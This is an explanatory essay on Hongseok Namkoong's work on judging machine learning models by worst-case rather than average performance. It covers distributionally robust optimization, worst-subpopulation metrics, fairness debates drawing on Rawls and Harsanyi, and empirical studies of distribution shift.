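# Hongseok Namkoong's case for judging machine learning models by their worst case rather than their average

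## What an average score hides

Hongseok Namkoong is an associate professor at Columbia Business School who works across operations research, statistics and machine learning. In his 2019 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Reliable machine learning via distributional robustness*, he objects to the standard practice of building predictive models to minimize their average error. He argues that such models break under small amounts of noise and do poorly on minority groups that are scarce in the data. These failures matter a good deal if the model reads medical scans or drives a car. In an overview of his research, Namkoong extends the criticism to "even the largest models trained on the entirety of the internet".

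### Terms

Loss measures how wrong one prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. Standard training aims to minimize the average loss over the whole population, and a standard test measures the average loss on new data. A subpopulation is any part of the population that makes up some share of the data, whether or not it has a name.

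Namkoong's lecture *Week 2* (2025) defines distribution shift as a mismatch between the training distribution P, the population the training data came from, and the target distribution Q, the population where people use the model. Real shifts usually mix two kinds. An X shift is a change in which inputs appear, such as more old people and fewer young ones, while age relates to the outcome exactly as before. A Y|X shift (read "Y given X") is a change in how the outcome depends on the recorded inputs, often because a variable that matters is missing from the record. In Namkoong's example, a one-bedroom flat rents for an average of $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so if the data list bedrooms but not cities, the same input has two very different right answers.

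Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, trains a model for the worst case in a set of distributions near P, called the ambiguity set. The developer chooses the set and looks for the model whose largest expected loss over it is as small as possible. If the set contains many ratios of young to old people, the model has to do tolerably at the least favourable ratio. Testing a finished model on its worst subpopulation and finding out why a deployed model got worse are separate tasks, and success at one of the three does not guarantee success at the others.

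### Two models

Suppose a company must choose between two speech recognisers, and a tenth of its users have an accent that the training data barely covers.

| | Share of users | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Small group | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Average | | 7.6% | 8% |

A has the lower average, so a company that chooses by the average picks it, and one user in ten gets a product that fails 40% of the time.

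The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the small group's share. A's average error is 4% plus 36 points times that share, so it passes B's 8% once the share exceeds one ninth. A company that ranked the models when the share was 10% would have them in the wrong order at 12%. At 20%, A averages 11.2% and B still averages 8%. A shrinking share is arguably worse. If half the small group gives up on the product, its share drops to about 5.3% and A's average error falls to 5.9%, even though none of A's predictions have improved.

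### The argument, step by step

Namkoong's case rests on four steps, and they are different kinds of claim.

1. An average weights each group by its size. This is arithmetic.
2. A small group can therefore fail without anyone noticing. That it *can* is still arithmetic: a 40% error rate in a tenth of the population adds only four points to the average. That real systems behave this way is an empirical claim with decent support. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, cite cases from speech and face recognition, language identification and automatic video captioning.
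3. The mix of groups changes once people use the model. This is empirical too, and the answer differs from one application to the next.
4. So reliability requires a test whose result does not depend on the mix. This is a value judgement, at least in part.

Someone could accept the arithmetic and the evidence but still resist the conclusion, because a company that can forecast its mix of users well might average over that forecast. Insisting on a test that ignores the mix assumes that protection against an unfavourable mix is worth some sacrifice, or that the company owes each group a decent product however small the group is. The test also has a technical limit. The small group's 40% stays the same when only the group's share changes, but if a Y|X shift changes how that group's outcomes depend on the inputs, the 40% may become 60%, and reweighting the old data would not reveal it.

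Namkoong also worked on a test that depends by design on how often each kind of case occurs. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned a model of ordinary highway traffic from public data and used it to estimate how often a self-driving system would come dangerously close to a collision. They steered the simulation towards dangerous scenes, which produced 2 to 20 times as many as plain random sampling, and corrected the estimate for this steering. The estimate assumes one fixed model of traffic and means little if that model is wrong. By contrast, loss on a worst subpopulation measures how badly a model does for the people or conditions it serves worst, however rarely they come up. A car could have a tiny accident rate overall but a high one on wet roads at night.

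### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Percy Liang first set out the argument in full in a 2018 paper. They use "representation disparity" to mean a low average loss that coexists with a high loss for some small group. They add that the disparity can worsen over time, because people who get bad service stop using the product and so stop supplying data. When the developer retrains on the remaining users, the small group counts for even less and its service gets worse again.

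"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" models each group's size in the next round as its current size times a retention rate, plus a fixed number of new arrivals. The retention rate falls as the group's loss rises. In every round, the developer fits a new model to the current users by standard training.

The smallest example from Hashimoto and colleagues has two groups of equal size. Every user in one wants the answer −1, every user in the other wants +1, and loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one the user wants. Standard training returns the mean, which is 0, so both groups suffer a loss of 1. This is fair and would last forever if nothing disturbed it. But if chance raises the +1 group to 51% of users, the mean moves to 0.02, the +1 group's loss falls to about 0.96 and the −1 group's rises to about 1.04. The retention rate is set at e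 to the power of minus the loss, so 38.3% of the +1 group stays, compared with 35.3% of the −1 group. After equal numbers of new users join each group, the +1 group makes up about 51.1% of users. The imbalance has grown by a tenth in one round and keeps growing in later rounds.

The fair answer is unstable if a group's loss rises too steeply as the mix tilts against it for new arrivals, who are split evenly between the groups, to restore the balance. Here the slope is 4, meaning that each percentage point of tilt adds 0.04 to the group's loss, and the steepest slope the new arrivals can correct is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. The fair answer is therefore unstable, and the only other resting points are those where the model returns one group's answer and ignores the other. In this example 63% of users quit every round, but lower attrition would not make the fair answer stable. If retention is e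 to the power of −c times the loss, the threshold is 2(e^c − 1)/c, which falls towards 2 as c shrinks, because when fewer people leave, the newcomers make up a smaller share of all users and correct the mix less. With absolute distance as the loss, no retention function can stabilise the fair answer, because the model's answer jumps to the larger group's position as soon as one group is larger.

This effect depends on users being free to leave. Hospital patients mostly cannot opt out of a triage model, so their share of the data would not shrink in this way. But disparities can also grow in other ways. University at Buffalo (2026) reports researchers' warning that algorithms influence the data used for later decisions, which can compound disparities.

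### Protecting groups nobody has labelled

In this setting the developer does not know who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are, and so cannot compute any group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues use DRO to limit these losses without knowing the groups. They choose an ambiguity set large enough to contain every group above some minimum size, so the worst loss over the set is at least as high as the loss of any such group. Reducing the worst loss therefore lowers the upper bound on each of these groups' losses.

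They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, which subtracts 1 from the ratio of Q's density to P's at each point, squares the result, and averages it over P. A group that makes up a share α of the population can be at most 1/α times as dense at any point as the population itself. Its divergence from the population is therefore at most (1/α − 1)², and an ambiguity set of that radius must include it. For a tenth of users the radius is 81, but a smaller one would do. The average of the squared density ratio over the population equals the average of the plain ratio over the group, which cannot exceed 1/α, so a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, or 9 for a tenth of users.

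In practice, the method ignores every training example with a loss below a cutoff and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. In a simulated classification task with two clusters of users, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of standard training on most runs, but stayed at about 80% under DRO.

An ambiguity set that contains every group also contains many distributions that are not groups. The resulting bound is close to the true worst-group loss when everyone within a group has about the same loss. It is loose when losses vary widely within groups, because the worst distribution can then combine high-loss individuals from every group, including one that does well on average. Models A and B show how loose the bound can be when loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Within a radius of 81, there is a distribution made up entirely of A's mistakes and another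 made up entirely of B's, so both models get a worst-case loss of 100%. With the tighter radius of 9, A gets about 87% and B about 89%, so the bound ranks A first, as the average did.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the looseness for this kind of loss and train on graded losses instead. They also concede that noisy data or an attacker's examples can look just like a minority group that the model serves poorly. They call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups DRO implicitly protects may not match the ones that have suffered historical discrimination.

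### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues ran a test with people, using 366,361 tweets from a corpus that separates African-American English from Standard-American English by the writer's estimated demographic group. They made five mixes, in which African-American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90% of the tweets, and trained two simple next-word models on each, one by standard training and one by DRO. Then 1,000 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard while one of the ten models suggested words, with fifty workers for each pairing of model and dialect. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the answers in their equations for user numbers to simulate what would happen over time.

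Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

This is encouraging evidence that DRO can improve a product for a minority it has no labels for. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, since nobody actually left anything: "retention" is a yes or no on a survey, and the rounds are simulated. The dialect belonged to the tweets and not necessarily to the workers typing them. There is also an oddity in the results. Under DRO the minority ended up *more* satisfied than the majority. Comments from the workers suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss used in training was a slightly poor stand-in for what people wanted. (Whether DRO holds up on real distribution shifts is a separate matter, and Namkoong's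 own later results are discouraging.)

### Rawls and the price of the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues justify giving priority to the worst-served group with John Rawls's difference principle, under which a just arrangement makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They treat accuracy as the resource to share out. They also adopt Rawls's claim that such an arrangement is stable because the people at the bottom have reason to go along with it or, in the case of an autocomplete system, to keep using it.

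The principle does not demand equality. A model with error rates of 3% and 7% would beat B on Rawls's test despite being less equal. Shah, Gupta and colleagues note in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* that constraints forcing groups towards equality often make the least advantaged group worse off too.

A utilitarian will object that helping the worst-off can do more harm than good overall, and in the example it does. Per 1,000 predictions, switching from A to B spares the small group 32 errors but adds 36 for the large group. The net increase of four may seem acceptable, but the rule sets no limit on the increase. A model that failed 39% of the time for everybody would also beat A on worst-group loss, while making 314 more errors than A. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that always choosing the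 option with the best worst outcome leads to absurd decisions. He added that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys any good fortune.

This objection succeeds against using worst-group loss as the *only* criterion, but it is much weaker against giving the worst group extra weight. Suppose the harm to a user grows with the square of the error rate, since a recogniser that fails two times in five is close to useless, while one that fails one time in twelve is an annoyance. Average harm is then 0.0174 under A and 0.0064 under B, so the utilitarian also picks B. Hashimoto and colleagues mention utilitarianism with diminishing returns as an alternative to Rawls and do not choose between them. A company that expects the small group to grow past a ninth of its users can also prefer B without holding any view on justice.

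The size of the sacrifice varies. The University at Buffalo describes a scheduling system from which researchers removed a racial disparity without losing efficiency. However, they did it by including race in the system's objective, and DRO is meant for developers who have no such labels. In contrast, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) prove in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that robustness sometimes slows a model's improvement as data is added.

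The appeal to Rawls also stretches his theory. Prindle Institute (2026) points out that he meant fairness to apply to the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, courts and economy. An autocomplete system is not part of that structure. *Towards Just AI Systems* adds that satisfying the difference principle in each model separately does not guarantee it for the whole. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals and that neither had simply misapplied decision theory. If he is right, no experiment will settle the underlying disagreement.

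Still, a utilitarian who cares about diminishing returns needs to know that model A fails 40% of the time for some group, and the 7.6% average does not show this. Such failures are harder to find when nobody has labelled the groups. Namkoong's later measure of worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, addresses that problem.

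## Measuring a model on its worst subpopulation

DRO changes how a developer trains a model. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) address the narrower task of estimating how badly a finished model does on the worst subpopulation of a given size. Their work extends a 2021 NeurIPS paper of the same title and has since appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

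They leave training aside mostly for practical reasons. DRO often produces overly cautious models and scales poorly. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong had already designed a training method for the same worst case, but each step solves an optimization problem with n² variables, where n is the number of training examples. For the 76,863 satellite images in the experiment below, that would be about 5.9 billion variables. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports a large experiment on patient data in which no robust training method consistently beat standard training, either overall or for the worst-served patients. Evaluation needs only a model's losses on fresh data, so it works on any model, whatever the training method.

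The usual way to check whether an average hides poor performance is to choose some groups in advance and report a score for each, but this can miss combinations of attributes. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for young women and old men but 10% for old women and young men, and the four groups are equally large. Women, men, the young and the old then all average 6%, so separate breakdowns by sex and age would not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found a real case of this in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, whose errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. Listing every combination doesn't help much because the groups become too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, which in a dataset of 4,788 patients leaves an average of fewer than five patients for each.

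### The definition

The evaluator first chooses the core attributes Z, the variables that define subpopulations. Z might contain age, race and income, or the place and year of a photograph, and it can include continuous variables. The conditional risk μ(Z) is the model's expected loss among cases with the same value of Z. Worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, is the highest average of μ(Z) in any subpopulation that is defined through Z and makes up at least a share α of the population.

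Of the infinitely many such subpopulations, the worst is the share α of people with the highest expected loss μ(Z). Any other subpopulation of at least that size must replace some of these people with, or add, people whose expected loss is no higher, so its average cannot be higher. W_α is therefore the average of μ(Z) over this group. Portfolio managers use the same quantity and call it conditional value-at-risk.

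Here is a population with five cells, each with its own value of Z.

| Cell | Share of population | Expected loss μ(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 4 |
| 5 | 5% | 6 |

The average loss is 1.5. The worst 10% consists of cells 4 and 5, so W at 10% is 5. At 20%, the worst share also includes cell 3, and W falls to 3.5. At 50%, three-fifths of the worst share comes from the cells with a loss of 1, so W falls to 2.

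An equivalent formula is easier to compute because it searches over a single number η instead of over populations: W_α is the minimum, over all η, of η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]/α. The minimum occurs when η is the cutoff between the worst α share and everyone else. For α = 10% in the example, η = 2 gives 2 + (0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 4)/0.1 = 5, as before.

An evaluator who has no particular α to test can start from the highest acceptable loss. The certificate of robustness, α*, is the smallest share at which W_α stays within that limit. If the limit is 2, the certificate in the example is 50%, so every subpopulation containing at least half the people has an average loss of 2 or less, but some slightly smaller ones do not. A smaller α* means a more robust model, because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations. A certificate of 50% is therefore a poor result, even though the model's overall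 average loss of 1.5 is within the limit.

### Estimating it from data

The evaluator can observe the loss on each case but not μ(Z), the average loss over all cases that share a value of Z, because most of those cases are not in the data. Li and colleagues therefore estimate μ(Z) with a second model.

1. Split data that the original model has not seen into several folds and set one aside. On the others, train a second model to predict the original model's loss from Z.
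2. Apply the second model to the fold set aside, and average the highest α share of its predicted losses.
3. Correct for the second model's mistakes by adding the average gap between actual and predicted loss among the cases in that tail.
4. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the results.

If the predicted losses in the tail average 5 and the actual ones average 5.6, the correction adds 0.6. Steps 2 and 3 together give a value very close to the average actual loss of the cases the second model placed in the tail. The estimate is therefore likely to err on the low side. If the second model puts the wrong cases in the tail, their true average loss is below W_α, so the original model looks safer than it is. The estimate of α* is arguably more sensitive to errors in the second model, since it leaves out step 3.

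Under some technical conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, even when the second model's error shrinks more slowly. In a simulation where the rule for the correct answer flips for 5% of cases, the estimates approached the true value as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

A model's performance is harder to estimate on small subpopulations. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove for finite samples grow as 1/α, because a tail average divides by α. If the second model's predictions are off by 0.1 on average across the population, and all of that error is in the worst 5%, the tail average could be off by 0.1/0.05 = 2. There is also less data, since 5% of 4,788 patients is only 239 people. Li and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty is fundamental.

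### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. Earlier research found that a linear model predicts the dose at least as well on average as more complicated methods. Since the linear model has far fewer parameters, one might suspect that it predicts poorly for unusual patients despite its good average.

Li and colleagues tested four models this way on the 4,788 patients: linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and the boosted-tree method XGBoost. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose, and Z contained every recorded feature, including genetic markers. The linear model performed similarly to the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%. All four did badly in the tail, with losses up to six times the average.

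So the test confirmed the choice a doctor would have made anyway for simplicity. That is useful reassurance but a weak test of the measure, because W_α did not change the decision and there were no later patients to check it on.

### Satellite images

In the satellite experiment, four models sort images into 62 categories of land use. Three started from standard training on the ImageNet photo collection: DenseNet ERM, which minimises average loss; DenseNet IRM, which adds a penalty meant to help across different domains; and DPN-68, which has a different architecture. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, builds on a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Li and colleagues computed W_α on images from 2002–2013, then tested the models on later images, from 2016–2018.

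| | CLIP WiSE-FT | DenseNet ERM | DenseNet IRM | DPN-68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Later accuracy | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Later accuracy, Africa | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Past loss | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.44 | 2.75 |
| Later loss | 2.84 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 3.55 |
| Later loss, Africa | 3.08 | 5.41 | 4.46 | 5.61 |

On past data, CLIP WiSE-FT and DenseNet ERM tied, while DenseNet IRM had the best average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had the best W_α, by a margin that widened as α shrank, and it later did best on every measure. Two other pairs of models gave the same result. In one, a CLIP-based model and ResNet-18 both had an average loss of 2.84, but W at 10% was 3.47 for the CLIP-based model and 5.05 for ResNet-18. The CLIP-based model's later accuracy was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18.

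This looks like a clear success, but three things weaken it.

The accuracy gap is much smaller than the loss gap. On African images, CLIP WiSE-FT is five percentage points more accurate than DenseNet ERM, while its loss is 3.08 compared with 5.41 for DenseNet ERM. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of about 4.13 on every image. DenseNet ERM's average loss in Africa is higher than that even though its top answer is right a third of the time, so it was extremely confident in many of its wrong answers.

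The tie on past data is also artificial. CLIP WiSE-FT is a weighted average of two networks, and Li and colleagues chose the weights so that its accuracy would match that of the other models. Its average loss was still 1.6, much better than the others', so they recalibrated its probabilities until its loss was as bad as the worst of theirs. They did this to see whether W_α could separate models that averages could not. But a practitioner with the original model would have picked it on average loss alone.

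The recalibration may also have lowered CLIP WiSE-FT's W_α. Between past images and later African ones, the model's error rate rises from 39% to 62%, but its loss rises only from 2.78 to 3.08. This suggests that the recalibration made the model less confident, which limits the loss from any single mistake. A model that gave every category equal probability would be useless, yet its W_α would be 4.13 at every α, which beats ResNet-18's 5.05. Counting errors instead would avoid this problem, but μ(Z) is harder to estimate for that loss, and Li and colleagues leave it to future work.

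Recalibrating does not change which answer a model ranks first, so the advantage in later accuracy is real. I would still count the three comparisons as closer to one success than three, because all three compare a CLIP-based model with one trained first on ImageNet.

### Choosing Z and α

The choice of Z can reverse the result. Of the two speech recognisers from earlier, A fails 40% of the time for a tenth of users and 4% of the time for the rest, while B fails 8% of the time for everyone. In this example, α is 10%.

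- If Z records accent, W is 40% for A and 8% for B, so B wins.
- If Z contains only attributes unrelated to the errors, μ(Z) is the same for everyone. W is then the plain average, 7.6% for A and 8% for B, so A wins.
- If Z contains the full input and the right answer, μ(Z) is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth includes all of a model's mistakes, so W is 76% for A and 80% for B, and A wins again.

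The evaluator thus doesn't have to name the groups to use W_α, but somebody still has to record attributes that tell them apart. Adding attributes to Z never lowers W_α, so a developer who wants a model to look good has a reason to include few. In the satellite experiment, defining subpopulations by region and year gave milder results than using all the metadata, and adding the image's true category made every model look much worse.

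None of this is unique to W_α. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that even simple group-by-group tests involve choices that influence the results, and they ask evaluators to document those choices. Evaluators could remove most of the room for manipulation by fixing Z before seeing any scores and using the same Z for every model.

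Choosing α is easier. An evaluator can plot W_α over a range of sizes or use the size of a real group. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group of patients aged 50 or over makes up 5%, and setting α to 5% protects every group of similar size. However, Li and colleagues admit that guarding against every subpopulation of that size may be too cautious, since the worst one can consist of people with little in common.

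### Bad models and hard cases

Even a good model can have a high loss. If the outcome for some group is as random as a coin toss, every model will be wrong about half the time on that group, and W_α will be high whatever the developer does. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* points out that the best achievable score differs between groups of patients, which makes it hard to say what the "worst case" should be.

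Comparing two models on the same data helps, because both are tested on the same unpredictable cases, but it does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the loss of 6 in cell 5 of the example is pure chance, and a better model cuts the loss in cell 4 from 4 to 2. W at 5% stays at 6 and does not reflect the improvement. One remedy would be to subtract the loss of the best available model for each value of Z and look for the worst *excess*. That requires a good reference model, and for small groups there may not be one.

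The four warfarin models have similar tails, which suggests that the recorded features do not determine the dose for some patients and that switching between these models will not help them. W_α is still informative here, because a patient whose dose is unpredictable is in as much danger as one whose dose the model predicts badly, and a doctor should know not to rely on the prediction. But the remedy is to collect more informative data or monitor the patient closely, rather than train another model.

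Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited representative data, will generally not score equally across named groups. Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones in every ethnic group. Its error rate will be 7% for a group in which 20% of patients are older and 13% for one in which 80% are, even though it is equally accurate for patients of the same age in both groups.

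Their remedy is to reweight the whole population until it matches the group on some variable, such as age, and then compare the two. If the gap disappears, the difference in age explains it. On US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. But when inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in every group, a terrible model that ignores group membership passes this test as easily as the best one.

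This criticism is weaker against W_α than against a demand for equal scores, because W_α is used only to judge whether the worst loss is acceptable, and 13% may or may not be, whatever explains it. Pfohl and colleagues also give a more serious warning. If the data systematically leave people out, the group scores and the adjusted comparison may both be invalid without assumptions about how the selection happened. W_α relies on the same kind of records, so it can reweight the people in the data but cannot measure the model's loss on a kind of patient who never reached the hospital.

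### Two related measures

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply the same idea to the effects of treatments and policies. They average the expected effect, rather than a model's expected loss, over the subpopulation where that effect is least favourable. Their main example is whether enrolling in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, makes people more likely to see a doctor. In survey data from 2009, the average effect was positive and statistically significant, but it lost significance over worst-case subpopulations as large as 80% of the sample. This suggested that a modest change in the population could undo the finding.

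In later years the average effect was indeed no longer significant. The groups that had benefited most, such as Hispanic people and recent immigrants, had become a smaller share of the population. By contrast, an experiment on public attitudes passed the same test. Americans object more to spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and this held for subpopulations as small as 20% of the population. In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong uses the Medicaid result to argue that distributional robustness is "a useful diagnostic". It is a good example, but the analysis assumes that the survey recorded everything that influences both enrolment and doctor visits. The effect may also have persisted in later years even though it was no longer significant.

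Like α*, the stability measure in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) is based on how far the population must shift to reach an unacceptable loss. Stability is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original population and one whose average loss reaches that threshold, so higher stability is better. This divergence is the average, over the new population, of the logarithm of the ratio of its density to the original density. In the five-cell example, the nearest population with an average loss of 2 has about 13% of its people in cell 5 and 8% in cell 4, up from 5% each, and the stability is about 0.06.

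Namkoong and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether a low-income person has recently visited a doctor. They used data from 2015 and let only a few core variables shift.

| | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |

LightGBM had the lowest error and the lowest stability, and its performance fell substantially in later years while the random forest and logistic regression held up. LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over time. The stability measure was less successful at showing how much the models differed. It rated the random forest much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, but the random forest and logistic regression did about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues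 concede that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

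## Whether the worst case resembles real change

DRO and W_α both depend on the choice of which populations to consider. If the worst of these never occurs, it is a poor guide to how the model will fail, and training for it may reduce accuracy without any benefit. Namkoong stresses this objection himself. In his talk on distribution shifts, he calls the usual choice of ambiguity set "arbitrary" and attributes it to mathematical convenience.

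### How the set determines the worst case

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an ambiguity set is meant to fit the available structural or statistical information. In practice, developers usually just pick a measure of distance and a radius.

Suppose a model predicts that people with a degree earn more than $50,000 and that everyone else does not. Half the training population has a degree, and 90% of degree holders earn more than $50,000, compared with 20% of everyone else. The model is therefore wrong for 10% of degree holders and 20% of the rest, or 15% overall.

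Now suppose the ambiguity set allows any person's weight to double at most. With the same data and model, the worst-case error rate depends on what can change. If only the share of degree holders can change, the worst population has no degree holders and the error rate is 20%. If the share stays at half but incomes can change within each group, the mistakes double in both groups and the error rate is 30%.

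The second kind of set soon includes strange populations. If weights can rise fivefold, then in the worst case everyone without a degree earns more than $50,000 but only half of degree holders do. No real economy is likely to look like this. The set includes it because reweighting individual cases can put more weight on the model's mistakes, as it did for speech recognisers A and B.

Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergence both reweight the people already in the data. Wasserstein distance, another popular choice, measures how far people's recorded attributes or outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another, so its worst case can include people who were never in the data. For example, it might change a 39-year-old's age to 41 if that makes the model err. Such changes represent noisy measurement reasonably well, but are a poor guide to what happens when the model is used in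 another state.

### The WhyShift study

Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong built a testbed called WhyShift to see what real shifts look like in tabular data (data in rows and columns). They presented it at NeurIPS in 2023 as *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* and have since expanded it under the title *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The 2023 version had five datasets, 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. A November 2024 revision kept the five datasets and reported 60,000 configurations, and the August 2025 version has eight datasets, 172 training-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. In each of these versions, they conclude that robust training does no better than ordinary methods.

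The original five datasets cover income, moving house and public health insurance in the US census, plus traffic accidents and taxi rides. Liu and colleagues trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They then used DISDE, Namkoong's method, to split each drop in performance into the parts due to X shift and Y|X shift. These are the seven pairs they selected in 2023. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight-line fit to training accuracy explains.

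| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
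| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues' headline finding is that Y|X shift was the main cause of the drop in 80% of 169 pairs whose accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Y|X shift was probably the main cause in most of these pairs, but the exact percentage deserves little weight because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Later in the paper, they say that Y|X shift caused over half the drop in 87.2% of pairs, which no whole number of pairs out of 169 can produce. They also give 169 as the number of *all* possible pairs in their seven settings, yet accuracy in one of those pairs, the New York one, fell by only 6.4 points. The finding also describes large failures, mostly between US states, and not distribution shifts in general.

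Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. A census record leaves out many of the economic and political conditions that affect a person's income, and these differ from place to place. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, so the researchers expect strong Y|X shifts to be rarer in image data.

### Why training scores stop predicting target scores

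Compare the income model above, which goes by degrees, with a lazy one that answers "no" for everybody.

| | Error rate, degree model | Error rate, always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 15% | 55% |
| X shift: only 20% have degrees | 18% | 34% |
| Y\|X shift: only 40% of degree holders earn over $50,000 | 40% | 30% |

The degree model predicts better than the lazy model for degree holders and equally well for everyone else, so it can't do worse overall when only the mix of people changes. It can do worse under a Y|X shift, because it has learned a link between degrees and income that no longer holds. The lazy model never learned that link, so it loses no accuracy. In general, a model that fits the training population better may rely more on patterns that are false elsewhere.

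An X shift can also reverse a ranking if each model is better on different inputs, as with speech recognisers A and B. But across a large collection of models, those that fit well should still fit well under X shift, and WhyShift roughly shows this. R² is 0.75 or more in the two settings where X shift dominates and at most 0.51 in the other five.

The pattern is not consistent, though. The taxi data have the largest share of Y|X shift and a middling R², while the accident data have a much smaller share and almost no correlation. The comparison also includes only two X-shift settings, and Liu and colleagues created one of them by resampling Californians by age because they found so few natural examples.

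### How DRO did

In 2023, Liu and colleagues ran 200 configurations of each method on each pair and kept the one that scored best on held-out data from the training population. DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings and lagged in the other four. Its results improved markedly when the researchers chose the configuration using target data, which DRO is supposed not to need.

This comparison was a little unfair to DRO. The DRO models all used neural networks, while many of the rival methods used XGBoost, which tends to do better on tabular data. Namkoong's talk presents a cleaner analysis of about 10,000 DRO models, which separates the effects of model type and ambiguity set. Model type mattered most, and tree-based models performed much better than the others. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent, and a set that helped predict one outcome might not help predict another.

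DRO is meant to help where a model does worst, so Namkoong also checked each model's accuracy in its worst state. DRO was unreliable there too. The one exception was a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which improved worst-state accuracy in predicting public insurance coverage. When the researchers trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from that version, accuracy again rose in the worst state but dropped a lot across the states overall.

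He also checked whether a computed worst case resembled any real state. He took the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California data and tested logistic regression models on it, one trained on each state. If the distribution had resembled a state, that state's model should have done well. No state matched, and even California's model had low accuracy.

This result is vivid, but the results for the worst state are more damaging because they show whether training against the worst case protects anyone in practice. An ambiguity set can be useful even if its worst member matches no real population, as long as training against it lowers the loss in real ones. Hashimoto and colleagues relied on this when they used an overly large set to bound the loss of every sizeable group.

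Zeng, Liu, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 7,650 pairs of states in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They turned each census row into sentences, used a language model to convert the sentences into numbers, and trained a small neural network on the result. They compared this network with methods that use the original columns, including five kinds of DRO, and counted only the pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point. The network came first in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. Fine-tuning it on 32 labelled people from the target state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%.

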